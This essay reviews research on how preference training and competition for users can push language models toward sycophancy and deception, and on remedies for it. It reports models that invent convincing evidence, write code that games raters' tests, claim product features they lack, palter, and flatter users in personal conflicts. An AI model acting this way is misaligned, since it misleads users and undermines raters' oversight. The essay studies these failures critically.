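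After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to fault. The starting model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. Its programs were also harder to follow, so raters relied on tests instead of tracing the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

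As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and raters' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. This supports the researchers' explanation that the models learned to persuade because the reward was faulty, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### Problems with that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The language model received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, and according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument. So in most cases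 neither model had enough information to identify the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, and prompted the language model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so missing text alone doesn't explain the slight fall they saw when they first reproduced the original training.

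This repeat covered only one of the three settings and used no human raters. It shows that training can make a model much more accurate when it has the relevant evidence, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. The criticism is also weaker for the programming result. The training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original team, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in programming.

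In that reply, Wen's team argues that the setup is realistic because many developers cut off long texts, and because a reward model that lacks the passage represents raters who have no time to check it. The second point reasonably describes hurried raters. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and its text never explained that the reward model lacked the passage.

The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training but useful evidence about the argument. Its design made premises 3 and 4 true for most questions, and training then rewarded persuasion. When the model and the reward model were given the story, answering correctly became the easier way to score well. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly those incentives affect standard training.

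### Indifference to truth

A model might also know that a claim is false and make it anyway. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested for this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wants a feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant can see their features, though its information is sometimes incomplete. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed the product had the feature.

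| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B. This resembles the medical example, since an honest assistant cannot give the pleasant news that "the cheapest one has what you want" when the feature is missing.

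Liang and colleagues then compared the model's claims with its beliefs. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to a statement's being true when they asked in multiple-choice form. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|$$

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserted the statement to the customer. A model that asserts only what it believes has an index near 0. So does one that consistently asserts the opposite, because a liar's claims still depend on what the liar believes. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

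Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs did not seem to become much less accurate, so the change was mainly in what it told customers. The index has a weakness, though. If a model says yes unless it is almost certain the answer is no, most of its claims are the same, which lowers the correlation even though its beliefs still influence its claims somewhat.

Training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The harm paltering did to customers nearly doubled. On a scale from −1 (buying an unsuitable product) to 1 (buying a suitable one at the lowest price), paltering lowered the result by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards.

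In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained the models in this experiment earlier, using another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the rater instead of people. It played the customer and chose between assistants before learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Satisfaction rose during training, while the benefit to the customer fell below zero. Both improved when the simulated customer learned more about the outcome before choosing. Waiting for the outcome made the assistant's advice something like an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge only after using it.

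In the shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues measured increases of 27% to 58% in four kinds of misleading language. The increases were smaller elsewhere, at 8% to 10% across a wider range of advice and 4% to 10% on political questions. The labels for misleading language are also uncertain. An AI judge assigned them, and when people labelled examples, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures on product features are more reliable because they depend on a simpler judgement about what the assistant claimed. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

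### Experts, sources and more time

The most practical reply is that companies can hire experts as raters, give them sources and allow an hour instead of three minutes. This reply targets premise 3, because these raters can perceive more errors. In the medical example, suppose pharmacists replace the untrained raters, and an error now loses two points instead of half a point. Reassurance still adds one point, but accurate answers rise from 60% to 86% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 3. Experts can miss some errors, as long as they penalise errors by more than the extra appeal that wrong answers have.

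Markets with hidden quality also benefit from expertise. Akerlof points out that merchants can profit by identifying good products and guaranteeing them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of these operations, which suggests that informed patients avoid some unnecessary surgery. Expertise is more valuable in preference training than in an ordinary market, because an expert rater's choices can improve a model for everyone who uses it, while an informed patient mostly protects one family.

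But expertise has limits. Wen's programming raters knew the language, had passed a trial stage and could run the code, yet they accepted many more wrong programs after the model's training. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with stronger or weaker raters, so the experiment doesn't show how much more expertise would have helped.

Sources help only if raters can interpret them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but a customer who knows nothing about cars still can't tell whether it needed replacing. A quotation has the same limitation. Wen's trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with real passages taken out of context, and raters who checked would have found those passages in the story.

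An expert's judgement also has to pass through the reward model, which may lack information about a drug interaction that a pharmacist looked up. The reward model may then learn only that pharmacists prefer cautious wording, and reward caution whether or not a risk exists.

More careful judgements also take longer, so the same money pays for fewer of them. In a thousand hours, people can make 20,000 three-minute comparisons or 1,000 one-hour comparisons, and 1,000 was too few for the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A company would probably do best to reserve slow, expert comparisons for subjects where quick ones often miss errors.

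### When the appearance is part of the quality

Premise 3 is false for many everyday requests, because raters can see the important qualities at once. They can tell whether a summary is the right length, whether an email sounds polite and whether a joke is funny. They can even check accuracy if they have the evidence and it is short. Preference training can therefore reduce falsehoods when raters can compare an answer with its source, as InstructGPT's results on summaries and similar tasks suggest.

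A different reply is that being liked is often part of being good, which calls the contrast in the conclusion into question. A toast that makes the wedding guests laugh has succeeded, and no hidden fact could make it a failure. The same is partly true of a condolence letter. In such cases, selecting for what people like is selecting for quality, even if all four premises hold for any factual claims in the text.

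Many answers mix the two, however. A worried patient benefits from a kind explanation, so raters are right to value kindness. Selecting for it doesn't have to make answers less accurate, because an answer can be both kind and correct, and that answer would score highest. Pleasing the patient conflicts with accuracy only when what the patient wants to hear is false, such as that unsafe tablets are safe.

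The conclusion holds in this narrower form. Selection favours the appearance of accuracy when wrong answers have an appeal that accurate ones cannot have, and that appeal outweighs the penalty raters give for errors. It can also do so when raters cannot detect errors and looking right is easier for the model than being right. These conditions are likely in health advice, product recommendations and difficult code, but even there they depend on the question, the model's knowledge and what raters can check.

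## Whether competition for users corrects the fault or deepens it

Preference training selects among one company's outputs, but companies also compete for users. This competition could correct the faults that come from training on approval if people leave chatbots that flatter or mislead them, but it would make those faults worse if people leave chatbots that contradict them.

### How users' choices reach training

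Unlike the figurative market inside training, the market for chatbots has several sellers, and users can switch between them. This market affects training most directly when a company trains its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Companies also select between whole models. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares how much each group likes its version or how often people return. The company is more likely to keep a version that pleases users, even if nobody scores individual answers.

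Public leaderboards have a similar effect. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn their votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to train on similar votes. They can also test several versions and release the one that wins most often, which is best-of-N selection applied to models instead of answers.

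Leaderboard voters may reward some flattery. Visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. At that rate, a model that was always more agreeable than its rivals, and otherwise equal, would gain about 60 points on a chess-style rating scale. The advantage from flattery itself is probably smaller, because the user was often right, and agreeing with a correct user isn't flattery.

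Competition can improve accuracy if users can recognise it. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated companies whose prediction programs learn only from the users who choose them. When one program is right about a user and another is wrong, the user is e^α times as likely to choose the correct one, so at α = 0 users choose at random. As α rose, each program specialised more in certain users and did worse on the population as a whole, but the predictions users received became more accurate. Adding competitors helped only up to a point (16 in one test), because each additional program left less data for the others.

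Ginart and colleagues mainly studied users who favour correct predictions. If wrong answers were more pleasant and users chose them more often, α would be negative, and the same competition would reward inaccuracy.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

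The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in the balance between two signals can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable error one point below a correction, while users' ratings put it two points above. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the error's overall advantage is

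$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

At w = 0.3 the error scores 0.1 points lower than the other answer, and at w = 0.4 it scores 0.2 points higher. If the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained ideally at β = 10 would give the error 27% of the time at w = 0.3 and 88% of the time at w = 0.4.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, which persuaded the company to release it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

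Users therefore both encouraged and discouraged flattery. Their immediate reactions helped to produce the flattering model and justify its release, but they also complained about it before its withdrawal. Complaints are a weaker check on mild flattery because fewer people notice it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering advice left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The participants still trusted the flattering models more and preferred them.

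Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe the measurements in an earlier version of the paper, a preprint (2025). For one test, they collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose top comment blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these. On general requests for advice, the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For a typical model this left 885 of about 3,000 answers, so the comparison with people covers only answers that took a side.

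In the preprint's first experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and then an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received flattering advice and people who received critical advice.

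| Participants' ratings | Invented conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right the user was | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

A company that chose between these two models by ratings or return visits would choose the flattering one. Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor telling people the advice came from an AI reduced the effect.

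The preference for flattery is less clear in the discussions of real conflicts, because the critical model had instructions to condemn the user's actions whatever they were. Some participants may have disliked it because it was unfair, and might have accepted fair criticism.

### Models trained to win an audience

Companies also use language models to write advertisements and other messages that compete for attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages about each subject, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between them. The readers saw only the messages, so they could not compare a pitch with the product's description.

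One training method fine-tuned the models on the winning messages. The other, used for the results below, also trained them to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama 3.1 | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen3 | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
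| Elections, Llama 3.1 | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen3 | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen3 | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also increased in both models. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media declined. The models behaved this way despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone appeared nowhere in the product description.

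The increases look larger in the paper's abstract because it gives relative changes. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Under the method that produced the 14.0% rise, Llama won 55.9% of comparisons, and about three more pitches in a thousand were misleading.

Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though they hardly won more often, so some of the increase in misleading pitches may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what readers rewarded. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two causes, but the main experiments compare the trained models only with each other and with their untrained versions.

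Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only read the pitches, whereas a customer who buys the watch case can return it if it isn't silicone, and a rival seller can point out the false claim. The experiment had no rival sellers, since the same model wrote both messages in each training comparison. So it shows the effect of selection by an uninformed audience, but doesn't test whether a market would later correct it.

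### Advice that moderated people's choices

The best evidence against a harmful race to flatter comes from an experiment that included people who decided without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 participants, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. They chose, for example, how much to invest in a fund, how much of $3 to give a stranger, and what earnings to forecast for a company. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

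Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chatbot, after talking to a standard chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's view. For the other chatbot, the figure was 77%.

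To measure polarisation, the researchers compared people who had initially leaned towards a higher answer with people who had leaned towards a lower one. Let U be the average final choice of the first group and D that of the second. The effect of the chat is

$$\Delta=(U_{\text{chat}}-U_{\text{alone}})-(D_{\text{chat}}-D_{\text{alone}})$$

A positive Δ means the chat drove the groups apart. With the standard chatbot, U fell by 0.113 standard deviations and D rose by 0.103, so Δ was about −0.22. The chat closed about a fifth of the gap between the groups, which was 1.03 standard deviations without AI. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected it to increase polarisation.

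Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard chatbot moderated people's choices because it was also informative. Someone who leans towards investing more has probably thought less about the reasons for investing less, so even a few opposing arguments may change their decision. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the standard chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

Some of the moderation may be an artefact of the three yes-or-no tasks, where random changes of mind also bring group averages closer together. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about the better option, the effect shrank from −0.21 to −0.13 but remained clearly negative in a version of the analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

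The participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that last difference was only marginally significant. All three effects are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, so in this setting a company would have gained more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

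The researchers also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The standard chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about 65% of them, and sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes models ever more flattering, at least in first replies about decisions like these, though competition had not eliminated flattery either.

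### How the two sets of results fit together

The two groups of researchers asked different questions.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts in which the user may have behaved badly | Mostly economic decisions |
| Alternative to the flattering chatbot | A chatbot that opposed the user | A standard chatbot, or no AI |
| Outcome | How right people felt and what they said they would do | What people chose, usually with money at stake |
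| Chatbot that people preferred | Flattering over critical | Standard over more flattering |

In both studies, people stayed closer to their original view when the chatbot flattered them more. In the economic experiment, the difference between the two chatbots was about 0.18 standard deviations. The results seem to conflict only when the comparison is with using no AI. The preprint's two experiments had no group without AI, so the flattering chatbot may have made people feel more justified, or the critical one may have made them feel less so.

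The preferences are compatible too. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Suppose that on a scale of flattery from 0 to 10, their critical chatbot is at 2, ordinary commercial models are at 6 and the extra-flattering chatbot is at 8. If people like 6 best, and their liking falls with the square of the distance from it, then

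$$\text{liking}=-(s-6)^2$$

where s is the amount of flattery. The three levels score −16, 0 and −4. People prefer ordinary flattery to criticism, as in the conflict experiments, and also prefer it to extra flattery, as in the economic one.

Competition would then push models towards 6 and keep them there. This would prevent an endless race, but it would not help users if the best advice were at 3, because a company that moved from 6 to 3 would lose customers. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best.

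That level probably depends on the subject. People who earn money for good decisions have a reason to want useful advice, while someone who has just argued with a friend may want reassurance. Participants in the economic experiment asked for AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The paper on that experiment also acknowledges that flattery could have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

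Moderate choices also do not necessarily show good judgement. Relative to when participants decided alone, the more sycophantic chatbot increased their certainty more than the standard one did but reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Users who judge a chatbot by how confident they feel afterwards could therefore prefer the less helpful one.

### Whether users who know about flattery correct for it

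People who know that a chatbot flatters them could protect themselves by discounting its agreement. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested in a simulation whether perfect reasoning would be enough to protect them.

The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round, she tells the chatbot which answer she leans towards, choosing each answer with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. With probability π, it gives whichever report best supports what she said, even if it has to make that report up. Otherwise, it picks one piece at random and reports it accurately.

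If the user trusts the chatbot completely, each report multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false answer once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Within 100 rounds, this happened in half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that always flattered, and almost never with an honest one.

A ban on invented evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. A piece of evidence picked at random and reported honestly supports the false answer 40% of the time. A flatterer that must tell the truth can still choose between two pieces of evidence, and at least one of them supports the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

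Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows how the chatbot works and estimates π as she goes along. She became falsely certain much less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, her risk was still significantly higher than with an honest chatbot. The risk declined once π reached about 0.6, because frequent flattery is easier to detect. Truthful flattery misled her more often than invented evidence did, probably because it was harder to recognise.

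These figures come from a simulation in which the chatbot is the user's only source of information. Real users can ask a friend or read a book, but they reason less well than the simulated user and do not know the chatbot's exact strategy.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive a related result for users who are unaware of the flattery. Let d₀ be what a user already knows, h a possible explanation, and d₁ an example that the chatbot makes up to fit the user's guess. Then

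$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The average belief is the same after the example as before it. Each user's guess comes from her own beliefs and the example comes from her guess, so across many users the examples follow exactly the pattern the users already expected. The users learn nothing on average, but each can become more confident as she sees more examples that fit her guess.

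An experiment tested this idea with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each of the first two guesses, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour and 8.4% when it was instructed to confirm the participant's guess.

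A chatbot told to praise participants enthusiastically did no worse than the default, at 11.8%, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did. A one-sided selection of facts may still mislead users who learn to ignore compliments.

Evidence about real users who know of the problem is more limited. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments. Some users had tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or asked a question while pretending to be someone else. Others wanted affirmation, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma. The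 researchers searched for discussions of flattery, so their sample provides little evidence about users who never noticed it.

Noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it. Chandra and colleagues cite the chat records of two men who came to suspect that a chatbot was flattering them but still became more deluded. In the economic experiment, participants who considered flattery a major drawback of AI responded to the standard chatbot's advice much as the others did. The experiment did not teach anyone about flattery, so it cannot show whether a warning would have helped.

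### What the economics of news predicts

Newspapers also have to decide whether to tell customers what they want to hear. In a 2005 model by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. If all readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but not more accurate, because every paper slants its stories the same way. If readers disagree, papers divide the market and slant towards opposite sides. Someone who reads all of them could still get a balanced picture.

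In Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model, readers want accurate news but have to judge which sources are reliable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a new source is equally likely to be always right or to guess at random. If the source confirms the claim, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50% to 62%. If it contradicts the claim, the probability falls to 29%. A source that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to agree with its readers, even if they don't enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

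The incentive changes if readers later discover the truth. If the contradicting report turns out to be correct, the probability that the source is reliable rises to 67%. A source therefore builds its reputation through accuracy on questions that events soon settle, such as whether a repair worked, and through agreement with readers where the truth stays hidden. Competition can help in this model, because a rival's report may expose a mistake.

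That protection may be weaker for chatbots than for newspapers. Two newspapers with different readers have reasons to slant in different directions, but two chatbots can both adapt to the same person. If a user tells both chatbots what she thinks, both may agree with her, and she may mistake their agreement for independent evidence. She would learn more from the second if she asked it the question without giving her opinion.

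## Changing what the selection rewards

Companies that compete for users may have little reason to remove flattery that users like. But a developer sets the scores, hires the raters and decides what they know, so it has more control over preference training than a regulator has over a market. If the comparison with a market is sound, the natural remedy is to keep the selection and change its rules.

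### Taxing agreement

The most direct change is to subtract points from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, much as a government taxes a harmful product. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. Among models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, training with this penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce.

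Training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers have a higher average weight, m₁, than the other answers, m₀. A penalty of λ points multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^{−βλ}, so the increase stops when m₁e^{−βλ} equals m₀. Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero if agreeing answers already have the lower average weight.

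In the four-answer example at β = 1, the agreeable error has a weight of 7.39 and the other three answers average 1.38. The penalty is therefore log(7.39/1.38), or 1.68 points, which lowers the error's score from 2 to 0.32. At β = 2 the penalty is 1.56 points.

| Answer | Start | β = 1, no penalty | β = 1, penalty | β = 2, no penalty | β = 2, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 30% | 15% | 22% | 4% | 12% |
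| Detailed correction | 20% | 27% | 39% | 19% | 61% |
| Agreeable error | 10% | 37% | 10% | 71% | 10% |
| Hedge | 40% | 20% | 29% | 5% | 17% |

With the penalty, stronger selection favours the detailed correction instead of the error. But agreement only returns to its starting level, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training stays sycophantic.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps agreement steady on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

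The main objection is that the penalty needs a reliable detector. The developer has to know which users are wrong, or the penalty will also discourage agreement with users who are right. The detector must also recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer supports a belief without stating it. Suppose half of the agreeable errors only offer tips for unlocking the rest of the brain, and the detector misses them. With the same penalties, agreement would rise to 26% at β = 1 and 57% at β = 2, and the detector would miss most of it.

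Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman made best-of-N selection less sycophantic by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their own penalty, so it is unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Letting raters buy information

Better-informed raters might avoid many faults, rather than the one known fault that a penalty corrects. One proposal would let raters buy information before they judge. Information is usually hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge it without reading it and has no reason to pay afterwards. A language model could read the information for the rater, decide whether to buy it, and keep no memory of the information if it decides not to.

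In this scheme, a rater has a problem to solve and a budget. The models in training offer information, and the highest bidder pays for the time spent considering its offer. The rater's assistant, another language model, reads the offer and decides whether to buy it. Before deciding, the assistant can buy information about the offer, such as evidence that a cited study doesn't exist. The seller's profit replaces the rating as the training reward. For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure medicine, a model could earn a reward by selling a warning about kidney damage to a rater who would otherwise have chosen the reassuring answer.

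The rater needs a reason to pay for accurate information. If a correct verdict earned an extra $1.50, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, information that raised a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 80% would be worth 45 cents to the rater. But a company can pay this bonus only if it can find out which verdicts are correct. Otherwise, the scheme depends on raters who care about the answer for their own reasons, such as users who will act on it.

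A false claim can also sell well if nobody profits from exposing it, which could easily happen if the sellers are copies of one model and share its mistakes. And the decision to buy information may reveal what it says. If raters would pay for proof that Bigfoot exists but not for proof that he doesn't, anyone who sees whether they paid learns which proof was offered.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model this way. The closest evidence comes from the simulated shopping assistant, which served customers better when they learned more about the outcome before choosing between assistants.

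### Paying for honest answers

Companies often check raters by comparing their choices with other people's, which gives raters a reason to guess the popular answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, instead rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. It works in four steps:

1. Each person answers the question privately.
2. Each person also predicts what share of the group will give each answer.
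3. An answer earns points if its actual share is higher than the group predicted, and loses points if it is lower.
4. Each person loses points for an inaccurate prediction.

The points in step 3 are

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of the answer}}{\text{predicted share of the answer}}$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40 people out of 100 say that the claim about using 10% of the brain is a myth, and 60 say it is true. If everyone had predicted a split of 25 to 75, "myth" earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points, and "true" earns log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority answer wins because it is surprisingly common.

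The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the claim is a myth expects more people to say so than someone who believes it is true does. Each person therefore expects their real opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that in a large group, an honest answer has the highest expected score if everyone else is honest.

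Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. They replaced the group of people with 64 of the model's own responses to the same prompt. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and each response gave an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The reward used no human choices or correct answers.

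Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. The table compares the truth serum with two methods that use correct answers.

| Training method | Needs correct answers | Answers changed by the user's opinion, after training | Gain in accuracy under pressure | Computing (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | No | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 |
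| Reward for correct answers | Yes | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | Yes | 1% | 22 points | 0.1 |

The truth serum raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, but fine-tuning on examples worked at least as well with about 1/80 of the computation. The truth serum is therefore most useful when correct answers are unavailable.

The results were weaker for the other four models. Three showed only small changes on the same questions, in either direction. For the fourth, the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick a version from partway through training, because the model later began to give the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for longer on average, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

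It is also unclear why the method works. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only accurate predictions, sycophancy fell almost as much, even though this reward does not depend on the answer. A related scoring rule with a stronger theoretical guarantee of honesty did not significantly reduce sycophancy. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers matters most, but they ran each experiment only once.

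A deeper objection is that the serum rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. If a model has learned a false belief, the reward encourages the model to keep it when a user pushes back, just as it would with a true one. Human raters would pose the same problem, because although the serum might discourage them from copying the popular choice, a rater fooled by a fluent answer would report the mistake honestly. The serum would also require many raters for each comparison, whereas OpenAI usually paid for one.

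### Checking answers against each other

Another method scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a small language model estimate the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model's answer earns

$$\log P(\text{first answer}\mid\text{second answer})-\log P(\text{first answer})$$

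The idea is that the small model can more accurately predict what others will say from a truthful, informative answer than from an evasive or invented one.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

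A weak judge may accept a persuasive lie, but here the small model only has to measure whether the lie helps it predict the other answers. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the prediction scores still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

The training experiment used four copies of the same model to produce answers, and only one was instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover groups that deceive together. Models with similar training data may also share a misconception without coordinating, and their false answers would then predict each other well.

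### Feedback that raters cannot profitably distort

Raters may also misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. Suppose three people want a chatbot's warmth set at 2, 3 and 6 out of 10, and the company uses the average, 3.7. The third person can raise it to 5 by claiming to want 10. If the company used the median, the setting would be 3 whether that person said 6 or 10, so exaggerating wouldn't help them.

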